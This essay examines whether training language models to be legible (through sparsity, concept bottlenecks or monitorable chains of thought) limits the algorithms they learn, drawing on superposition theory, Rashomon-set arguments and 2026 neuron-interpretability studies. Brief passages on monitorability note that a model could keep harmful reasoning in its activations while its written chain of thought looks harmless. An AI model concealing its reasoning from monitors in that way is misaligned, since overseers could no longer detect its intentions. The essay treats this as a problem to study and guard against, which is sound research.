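# Does training a model to be legible restrict which algorithms it can learn?

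## What would it mean for legibility to restrict a model's algorithms?

Engineers choose a neural network's general structure, or architecture, and a procedure for correcting its mistakes. Training on examples then sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. The trained network may work very well, but these numbers don't come with an explanation of how it works. Researchers can try to work out an explanation after training. They can also apply legibility pressure, which is any part of the training or architecture meant to make the network's computation easier for people or automated monitors to understand.

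The usual worry is that legibility makes a model less capable, because a network free to use any internal arrangement can presumably find better ones than a network restricted to legible arrangements. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes this as the view that interpretability is a tax on capability, and disputes it. The disagreement is hard to follow without defining some terms, because "tax" can mean several things and whether there is one depends on which two models are compared.

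### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and does arithmetic on those numbers. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. Parameters are the weights plus a few other adjustable constants. A neuron's activation is the number it produces on a particular input, so it varies with the input.

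A layer is a group of neurons that process the same input in parallel. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so a pronoun's position can receive information about the name it refers to. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons in the strict sense and process each position separately.

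Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At a given position, after k pairs of layers, it holds

hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ),

where h₀ is the token's initial list of numbers and the a's and m's are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. A late layer can therefore pick up what any earlier layer added. The sum helps an analyst, who can take it apart term by term, but a great many components have to share the same limited space. Some neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, a network's use of shared neurons or directions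 to hold more features than it has neurons.

Training needs a score to improve. For a model that predicts text one token at a time, the score is the training loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all N positions,

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights slightly, many thousands of times. Because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, two models with the same loss can differ on a particular skill.

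Reasoning models also write text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. While a transformer processes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits the serial depth of the computation, the number of steps that must follow one another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that a model can bring a late result back to its early layers only by writing tokens and reading them again. The model therefore has to use the text as working memory when a task needs more serial steps than its layers allow.

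An algorithm is the sequence of internal steps by which a model turns an input into an output. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) includes a task in which a model must close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One algorithm finds the opening mark and copies its type. A hypothetical alternative counts the marks of each type and picks the type with an odd count. The two agree on most code but differ on a string that begins `"it's`, where both counts are odd, so a test set without apostrophes would not distinguish them. To tell which algorithm a network uses, an analyst looks for the circuit, the subset of units and connections that carries out the behaviour.

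### Where the pressure falls

Weight sparsity means that most of a network's weights are exactly zero. People want it because they can follow a neuron's few remaining connections by hand. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on any one input, so an analyst has fewer neurons to explain for each output.

Developers can also impose larger structures. A modularity regularizer is a term added to the training loss that rewards the network for splitting into weakly connected parts, so that someone could study or repair one part without understanding the rest. A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units stand for named concepts and through which the prediction must pass. A bird classifier might have to identify "red wing" and "hooked beak" in a photograph, then predict the species from those concepts alone. Bottlenecks let people read a prediction in their own terms and overrule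 a concept the model got wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a fixed list of concepts a semantic constraint and contrasts it with structural constraints such as sparsity and modularity, under which the model still learns its own features.

Developers can also put pressure on a model's written reasoning rather than its internal computation. They try to keep the chain of thought in text that people can follow, because a monitor that reads it may catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from what it observes. OpenAI regards reading the chain of thought as immediately useful but brittle, and fully reverse engineering the computation as less useful so far but potentially more complete.

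### Lost, relocated or kept

When a developer applies one of these pressures to a model, there are three possible outcomes for each ability, and the outcome may differ between abilities.

The model may lose the ability. The obvious sign is failure on tasks that a comparable unrestricted model passes, but failure alone is weak evidence. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. A different prompt or a little extra training might bring it out. The case for a real loss is stronger when the model still fails after such attempts, and when making it larger, training it more or giving it more room to write does not help.

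The model may instead keep the ability and compute it in a part that is harder to inspect. Performance scores will not reveal this relocation, but an experimenter can detect it by blocking or editing the legible part and finding that the answers hardly change. Korbak and colleagues raise this possibility for written reasoning, where a chain of thought can look harmless because the harmful reasoning took place in the activations. Relocation can be harder to detect in concept bottlenecks. Barez and colleagues describe variants that let each concept carry extra information, which recovers accuracy but also lets uninterpretable information leak through the bottleneck. Blocking the concepts in such a model would also block the leaked information, so the answers would get much worse even if they depended on the leak. A better test replaces the model's concept values with plain, correct ones supplied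 by a person. If accuracy falls, the model was probably using the concept units to carry something besides the concepts.

The third outcome is a legible solution that is just as good. Showing this takes the most evidence, because the experimenter has to establish both that performance is equal and that the legible account is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computes. The two standard checks for a circuit are whether it is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when the experimenter disables everything else, and whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour collapses when the experimenter disables the circuit. A common way to disable a unit is to freeze its activation at its average value. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and concede that it is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

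Researchers also need to check whether a model trained to be legible is actually legible. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluations mostly rely on proxies such as sparsity or modularity, and that a sparse network can still have polysemantic features. A developer could therefore accept the drawbacks of sparsity and gain very little understanding of the model.

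### Three senses of "restrict"

The same survey describes a trade-off for each family of legible designs. Some designs limit what a model can express, some make it harder to train, and some make training more expensive. Fixing one of these problems may not help with another.

In the strictest sense, a constraint restricts algorithms if no permitted setting of the weights would carry out the algorithm in question. Whether it does depends on the model's architecture and size. A transformer with few layers and no room to write out intermediate steps cannot run a procedure that needs more serial steps than it has. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues observe that a weight-sparse network becomes strictly more expressive if it grows while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. Specifying where L₀ nonzero weights sit among N possible positions takes roughly L₀ × log N bits, so a larger N allows many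 more layouts for the same number of connections. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, if the list of concepts omits something the task depends on and nothing leaks, extra width after the bottleneck cannot recover the missing information.

A constraint can also leave the algorithm expressible but prevent training from finding weights that implement it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the inefficiency of their sparse models, because training leaves many neurons dead and probably does not explore the possible patterns of connections as efficiently as it could. Evidence for this kind of restriction would be a set of weights, built by hand or copied from elsewhere, that obeys the constraint and does the task even though training from scratch fails to find it. A better training method could remove the restriction without any change to the model's design.

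Finally, the model may be able to express the algorithm, and training may find it, but running it in legible form takes more arithmetic, memory or text. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the most interpretable representation of a computation and the most efficient one will probably differ. Their rewriting of attention shows why. An attention head, one of the independent units that make up an attention layer, uses two thin tables of weights in turn to determine what information it copies. In a model of width 1,000 with heads of size 64, the first table reduces 1,000 numbers to 64 and the second expands them to 1,000 again, which takes 128,000 multiplications per token. An analyst would rather look at the product of the two, a single table that relates the head's input directly to its output. Using this table gives exactly the same answer but takes 1,000,000 multiplications, about eight times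 as many.

### What to hold fixed

Every claim about the downsides of legibility compares a legible model with another model, and the choice of that other model can determine the result. The invented numbers below show how. Each network consists of ten square tables of weights, and both legible networks keep one weight in 64 and set the rest to zero.

| Invented network | Width | All weights | Nonzero weights | Loss |
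|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 10 million | 10 million | 2.0 |
| Legible, same width | 1,000 | 10 million | about 156,000 | 2.4 |
| Legible, eight times the width | 8,000 | 640 million | 10 million | 2.0 |

If we match models by total parameters, including zeros, we compare the ordinary network with the narrow legible one. The ordinary network does better, 2.0 against 2.4, and a reader might conclude that legibility destroys ability. If we match by nonzero parameters, which counts only the connections in use, we compare the ordinary network with the wide legible one. Each has 10 million nonzero parameters, and they perform equally well.

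Matching by training compute gives both models the same total number of arithmetic operations during training. Madsen and colleagues do this with IsoFLOP comparisons, in which they fix the total number of operations, train models of several sizes with that total, and repeat the process for other totals. In the invented case, suppose that multiplying by zero takes the hardware as much work as multiplying by any other number. The wide network then needs 64 times as many operations per token as the ordinary one, so with the same total it would train on only 1/64 as much text and would almost certainly finish with a worse loss than 2.0. Software that skipped the zeros with no overhead would remove most of that disadvantage, although the network and its algorithms would be the same.

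A loss-matched comparison takes two models with the same prediction error, whatever their size or compute. It is useful for studying what the models do internally, because it rules out the possibility that one has simpler circuits only because it predicts worse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues compare circuit sizes in sparse and dense models on this basis. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the idea during training by removing attention connections from an already trained model while constraining the loss to stay at its original level. Because the method holds prediction error equal, it cannot reveal a general loss of ability. Any disadvantage of legibility must instead appear in size, compute or some individual skill that the average loss doesn't show.

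The wide network in the table is also less sparse per neuron than the narrow legible one. Each of its neurons takes input from about 125 others, compared with about 16 in the narrow network and 1,000 in the ordinary one. Widening recovered the loss but made each neuron's inputs less sparse, so researchers comparing the networks have to measure legibility again at the new size. They face the same kind of choice with written reasoning, where they can compare models that write equally long chains of thought or models that reach equal accuracy. The capability or compute that a developer gives up to keep the reasoning monitorable is called the monitorability tax, and its size will also depend on which of these is held fixed.

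## Is there a reason to expect a legible solution to cost more?

The main theoretical reason to expect legibility to be a disadvantage is superposition. If a network gains a great deal by letting features share neurons, a network that gives every feature its own neuron loses that gain. The opposing argument, from statistics, is that many prediction problems have a large number of nearly equally accurate solutions, so some of them are probably simple. The first argument depends on whether we count neurons or connections, and the second on how noisy the data are.

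### How rare features can share neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial features to find out when sharing pays off. Each network compresses a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

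h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers set each feature to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise gave it a random value between 0 and 1.

One of these networks had to fit five features of varying importance into two numbers. When every feature was active on every input, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five.

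A network can store two features in a single number with few errors if the features are rarely active. Suppose it stores h = x₁ − x₂, then recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is zero, h is 0.8 and the network recovers both values correctly. If both features are 0.8, h is zero and the network loses both. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000. A network that stored only the first feature would miss the second on one input in 100.

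*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, when only one of the features is present, from simultaneous interference, when both are. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, the rate of alternating interference is proportional to p and the rate of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². Making the features ten times rarer therefore makes simultaneous interference a hundred times rarer.

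The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the network would reconstruct the second feature as −0.8 whenever the first was 0.8. Elhage and colleagues find that a purely linear network never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions, because the interference outweighs the benefit. A ReLU lets the network remove negative interference without adding error, as long as only one feature is active. Wide layers also have far more room for sharing than narrow ones. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

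Adding a penalty on hidden activations to the loss easily removes superposition in these toy networks, but the networks then reconstruct their inputs less accurately. Elhage and colleagues expect a large drop in performance in real language models too, if the number of neurons stays fixed. Many features in text are very rare. A language model may have information about a minor public figure who comes up less than once in a million tokens, and a neuron dedicated to that person would be idle nearly all the time.

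### From storing features to computing with them

A network also has to compute with the features it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron in the trained networks served a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons served several features each, until all of them did.

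*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a task that makes the saving easier to calculate. The network receives m features, each either on (1) or off (0), with only a few on at once. It has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only when both features are on. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With m = 1,000 there are 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair takes 499,500 neurons, all monosemantic.

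Their alternative connects each neuron to a random selection of features. For example, each of 10,000 neurons could connect to a random 5% of the 1,000 features, with a weight of 1 and a constant of −1. A neuron then gives a positive output when at least two of its 50 or so features are on. Any two features, say "French" and "legal document", share about 25 neurons, and we can estimate their AND by averaging the outputs of those 25. If both features are on, all 25 neurons output at least 1. If "French" is on with an unrelated third feature instead, only the neurons also connected to that feature respond, about one in twenty, so the average is around 0.05. A threshold of one half separates the two cases nearly every time.

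In this example, 10,000 neurons compute what would otherwise take 499,500, but each responds to about 1,200 different pairs. Each neuron has few connections. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that theoretical constructions of this kind generally rely on sparse weights, which limit the interference each neuron receives from irrelevant inputs. Weight sparsity and superposition are therefore compatible.

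Hänni and colleagues put the number of neurons for this task at roughly m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, when the input features are themselves in superposition. For m = 1,000, that is 100 neurons instead of 499,500. The m^(2/3) figure comes from their theorem on deep networks, which need extra layers to stop errors from building up. For a single layer, they prove a smaller figure of √m, or about 32 neurons for the same m.

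The logarithmic factors matter in practice, though. Proving that every pair is computed correctly on every permitted input requires larger groups of shared neurons than the 25-neuron groups in my example, which increases the width.

 

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that even in the easiest version, where every input feature has its own neuron, the guaranteed width grows with the eighth power of log m. For m = 1,000 and natural logarithms, that power is about 5 million, ten times the number of neurons in the simple design. The theorem shows how the required width grows as m becomes very large, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many neurons a network of this size needs.

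### Counting connections instead of neurons

Adler and Shavit (2024) studied the limits of this kind of compression in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider an architecture that must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, given the right parameters. Each list needs its own parameter setting, and B bits can distinguish only 2^B settings, so B must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible lists. That logarithm is of order m′ log m′. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. A layer of n neurons fed by n others has n² weights, so a network with a fixed number of layers needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons.

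For m′ = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bound is about 92,000 parameters and 300 neurons. It has the same form if the network may make mistakes on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs. Adler and Shavit construct a network that nearly meets it with on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons, or about 900 here. Computing therefore takes many more neurons than storage, where the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

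For m′ = 499,500, Adler and Shavit's lower bound is about 2,600 neurons, while Hänni and colleagues' formula gives 100. Shi and colleagues explain that the results don't conflict because they concern different tasks. Hänni and colleagues' network always computes every pair, so its parameters don't have to record a choice of pairs, and random connections are good enough. In Adler and Shavit's task, the parameters have to specify which ANDs to compute and where each answer goes. Shi and colleagues add that a fair comparison would also count the resources used to read out the answers. In the example with 10,000 neurons, averaging 25 neurons for each of 499,500 pairs takes about 12.5 million readout weights. A language model is probably closer to Adler and Shavit's case, because training has to record which combinations of features matter.

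A network with one neuron per AND needs many more neurons than this minimum, but it doesn't need more connections. Each AND takes two inputs, so 10,000 of them require 20,000 nonzero input weights. The table compares this design with Adler and Shavit's construction, assuming 1,000 input features and ignoring the construction's unknown constants.

| Network for 10,000 ANDs | Neurons | Weights, including zeros | Nonzero weights |
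|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per AND | 10,000 | 10 million | 20,000 |
| Adler and Shavit's construction | about 900 | about 850,000 | up to 850,000 |

Twenty thousand weights can be enough, despite the lower bound of 92,000 parameters, because the bound is on bits, and most of the information in a sparse network is in the positions of its nonzero weights. Specifying one of 1,000 inputs takes about 10 bits, so a list of 20,000 connections takes about 199,000 bits. Any architecture that can compute every ordered list of 10,000 different pairs needs at least 189,000 bits, so the monosemantic design is within about 5% of the minimum for any network.

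The same holds for circuits more complicated than ANDs. *Circuits in Superposition* describes how to pack many small circuits into a large network when only a few of them are active at a time, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects its treatment of errors that build up over several layers. Both conclude that the small circuits must have fewer parameters in total than the large network. Suppose each layer of the large network has 1,000 neurons and a million weights, and each small circuit is 10 neurons wide, with 100 weights per layer. If the circuits don't share neurons, 100 of them fit, and they use only 10,000 of the million weights. If they do share neurons, the upper limit is roughly 10,000 circuits, though logarithmic factors and the number of circuits active at once reduce it. Building those 10,000 circuits separately would take 100,000 neurons per layer but still only a million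 nonzero weights.

Superposition thus uses weights that would otherwise be zero, and its value depends on the resources those zeros would take up. In a related argument about compute, Elhage and colleagues suggest that if a model did arithmetic only for active neurons, superposition would probably stop being optimal, because a developer could split each polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones with about the same amount of arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models partly meet this condition. They divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token, so they can have many more neurons for a similar amount of arithmetic.

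This accounting could underestimate the resources that legible networks need. Hardware that can't skip zeros would have to process all 10 million weights in the table's first row. The count of two connections per AND also assumes that the inputs are already legible. If the 1,000 features arrived in superposition across 100 numbers, each neuron might need all 100 numbers to pick out its two features, which would mean a million connections instead of 20,000. Making one layer legible inside an otherwise ordinary network could therefore add a lot of computation even if making every layer legible does not. All of these bounds also ignore constant factors, and a factor of ten would matter a great deal to a developer.

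The idealised tasks may also be a poor guide to real networks. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take many values instead of two, and that many of these features may not be rare. Adler and Shavit's bound is sharpest when the outputs must come in a specified order, and weaker otherwise.

It is also unclear how readily training finds the efficient shared solutions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the loss punished large errors more heavily, it learned to share neurons between features, using five to seven for each. If ordinary training often misses the gains from superposition, a network loses less by avoiding superposition in order to be legible.

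### Why many good models might include a simple one

The opposing argument begins with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many datasets admit very different models with about the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

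R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the user will tolerate.

If every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, meaning that the two make similar predictions, then every ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model. A set with room for ten such balls that don't overlap therefore contains at least ten simple models that are accurate enough. A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee this, because simple models also have to approximate complex ones closely. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) consider that assumption reasonable for decision trees, where shallow trees can stand in for deeper ones.

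They also explain why these sets of similarly accurate models are often large. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that identical inputs can lead to different results. A complex model trained on noisy data tends to fit accidents of the sample and do worse on new cases. The modeller responds by switching to a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of that class performs about equally well.

The evidence comes mostly from tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded values. Rudin and colleagues use a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining black-box models. The task is to predict from 23 variables whether someone will default on a loan. The organisers believed that no interpretable model could match the black-box models. An eight-layer neural network had a test accuracy of 72.2% and boosted trees 72.3%, while an interpretable two-layer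 additive model reached 73.8%. The margins of error were about two percentage points, so these differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%.

The accurate models worked differently. Scrambling one variable, an external estimate of risk, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of the additive model by only 1%. On this problem, at least, a developer who insists on a legible model may get a different algorithm without losing accuracy.

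Across 52 public datasets, Semenova and colleagues consistently found that as they allowed more complex models, the best achievable training error fell at first and then levelled off, while accurate models became a smaller share of the model class. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, similarly reports that complex methods did no better than logistic regression at predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City.

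### Does this apply to language models?

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems and does not count computer vision or language among them. If a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair, so a better model can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy. Rudin observes that extremely complex neural networks dominate both fields.

Next-token prediction doesn't fit this classification perfectly, because text is noisy too. Many words could follow "She opened the", and no model can be sure which one the writer chose. But simple models do well on noisy tabular data largely because there is too little data to separate real patterns from accidents. Developers train language models on so much text that even small gains from added complexity show up reliably in the loss. Noise alone is therefore not enough reason to expect simple models to do as well on language.

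"Simple" also has to mean something different for language models. Rudin means models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. A language model that can recall millions of facts could not be that small, because its parameters have to store those facts. A weaker claim might still hold, namely that among large models of similar accuracy, some have a more understandable internal organisation than others.

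Neural networks have many equivalent versions. In Elhage and colleagues' compression networks, replacing the weights W with OW, for any rotation O, rotates the hidden numbers but leaves the outputs exactly the same. If the network stores two features at right angles in two dimensions, one of these rotations gives each feature its own number, but no rotation can do this for five features in two dimensions. So there can be infinitely many equally good models of a given width, none of them monosemantic, even if a wider network could be both accurate and monosemantic.

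Vision provides more direct evidence. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that image networks restricted to reasoning from example cases, or to keeping concepts separate, were as accurate as unrestricted ones. These results establish that legible solutions exist for those tasks without relying on noise, but not that they exist for the much wider range of things a language model does.

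*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the Rashomon idea to language models by narrowing the set during training. The paper points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation of an ordinary network describes one arbitrary member of the set, because another training run could have produced an equally good model with different internals. Its method fixes a library of concepts in advance and makes every model build its output from them. The theorems about simple models don't cover this case, so we have to measure whether the narrower set still contains a model as good as the best unrestricted one.

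Even where an accurate legible model exists, it may be hard to find through optimisation, as *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) concedes. Rudin criticises Breiman for overlooking this problem when he judged decision trees to be mediocre predictors. He relied on CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds trees by rules of thumb, whereas modern methods can find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes. Researchers could make the same mistake with neural networks. If a legible model does worse than a well-trained ordinary one, a better training method might close some of the gap, so the gap is an upper limit on the performance that must be given up for legibility in that setting.

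## How legible are ordinary networks already?

The disadvantage of making a network legible also depends on how legible it would have been anyway. Legibility pressure has to change a tangled network much more than one that is already mostly readable. In October and November 2026, researchers disagreed sharply about which kind ordinary training produces.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as readable. A neuron is readable if a short description predicts when it activates or what it contributes, while a computation is readable if someone can follow how the neurons combine to produce the output. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the hope that if each neuron corresponds to a simple concept, an analyst might work out the algorithm by looking at which concepts feed into which. Doing so also requires the important connections to be few enough to follow and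 easy to tell apart from the unimportant ones.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Much of the early evidence that networks are tangled came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. The most famous tangled neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers attributed to superposition.

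Cammarata helped to establish this explanation but rejected it in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how the interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron changed. Researchers used to identify a neuron's role by having an algorithm generate the image that activated it most. The training photographs included many cats and dogs, so these images contained whiskers and fur even when the neuron wasn't detecting animals. Cammarata's team generated images that activated the network more like real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed the cat-and-car neuron. They concluded that it detects V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame or the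 spray from a fireboat, and that round shapes suppress it.

They also revisited the circuit that had introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They report that these neurons detect objects that are symmetrical and facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both cars and dogs. Cammarata had thought that the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but found no later neurons that used the combination.

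Cammarata then retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. The size of the model and the training data stayed the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of neurons were now easy to interpret. The interpretability tools had also improved, and they reportedly make even the original InceptionV1 much more readable. But Cammarata finds that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained, so the architecture seems to explain part of the difference.

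Legibility could be a by-product of better training. On Cammarata's account, the late layers were messy because flaws in the architecture had stopped them from learning properly, and the changes that fixed this also made the neurons readable, though nobody had designed them to. If this account is right, a developer could get better learning and more readable neurons from the same improvement, with no trade-off. Legibility pressure also shouldn't be credited with all the difference between a legible network and a poorly designed ordinary one, because a better ordinary design might have achieved much of it.

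Cammarata also tested whether neurons became tangled in smaller networks. The improved network remained broadly legible across a 300-fold range of sizes, but the smaller versions had coarser concepts. For example, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. 高 describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were readable, and a single "curves and rings" neuron had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

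The harsher test is weaker evidence against superposition than it might seem, because curves and circles appear in most photographs, and features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues shared neurons when they were rare. A better test would involve thousands of rare features, such as the people and places a language model has information about. A layer that merges ten curve detectors can also no longer tell those curves apart, at least at that point in the network, so neurons can stay readable while the network becomes less capable.

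### Does each neuron have one job?

Earlier studies of language models had found very few readable neurons, and Cammarata cites two from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

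In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in many current language models compute two weighted sums of their inputs, g and u, and combine them as

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

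The first sum, g, acts as a gate. When g is very negative, SiLU(g) is close to zero, so the neuron contributes almost nothing. When g is positive, the activation has the same sign as u, so one neuron can have different effects in different contexts. Counting poles is therefore more lenient than counting neurons. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and many of those neurons might have two jobs in total.

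The percentage also depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one counts. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An analyst could call this one job or several. An automated tool also listed an unrelated job for the neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

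Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows by small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under recursive generalization, an analyst can trace how one of a neuron's features led to the next, whereas under superposition an analyst could infer almost nothing about the others from one feature, because the network could have grouped them in many other ways. But an imaginative analyst could find a path between almost any two concepts, so we need tests that a bad description would fail.

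*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provides three such tests. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, is a companion to Cammarata's essay. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and described each neuron in ordinary language. The researchers then gave the descriptions to another model, the judge.

First, the judge had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, since a vague description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most random ones.

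In the second, more demanding test, the judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token in passages where the neuron was highly active. These estimates repaired 73% of the damage from disabling the neuron that could be repaired. For example, if disabling a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible substitute could undo 8 of them, the estimates would undo about 5.8.

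Finally, the judge wrote text intended to activate the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the strongest activations, rather than just summarising the examples the agents saw.

All three tests measure how readable neurons are, mainly when the neurons are strongly active. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of texts matters just as much. People want interpretability partly to predict behaviour in untested situations, so the paper calls for results on jailbreaks, gibberish, strange tokens and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web pages may not hold for these.

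*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has one simple role when judged by its output, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention "John".

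Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, so it doesn't follow that 99% of neurons are monosemantic. They also find that, across most of the network, a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to another layer, so an analyst can compare neurons in different layers without translating between them.

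Finally, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The computation that recalls a fact may therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Even an imperfect reading of a network can be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. They generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

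Other researchers disagreed about Cammarata's essay. One called it the year's most important AI paper, according to a Newsroom America report (2026), while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone can describe nearly every neuron well and still know very little about how they work together.

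### How many neurons does a prediction need?

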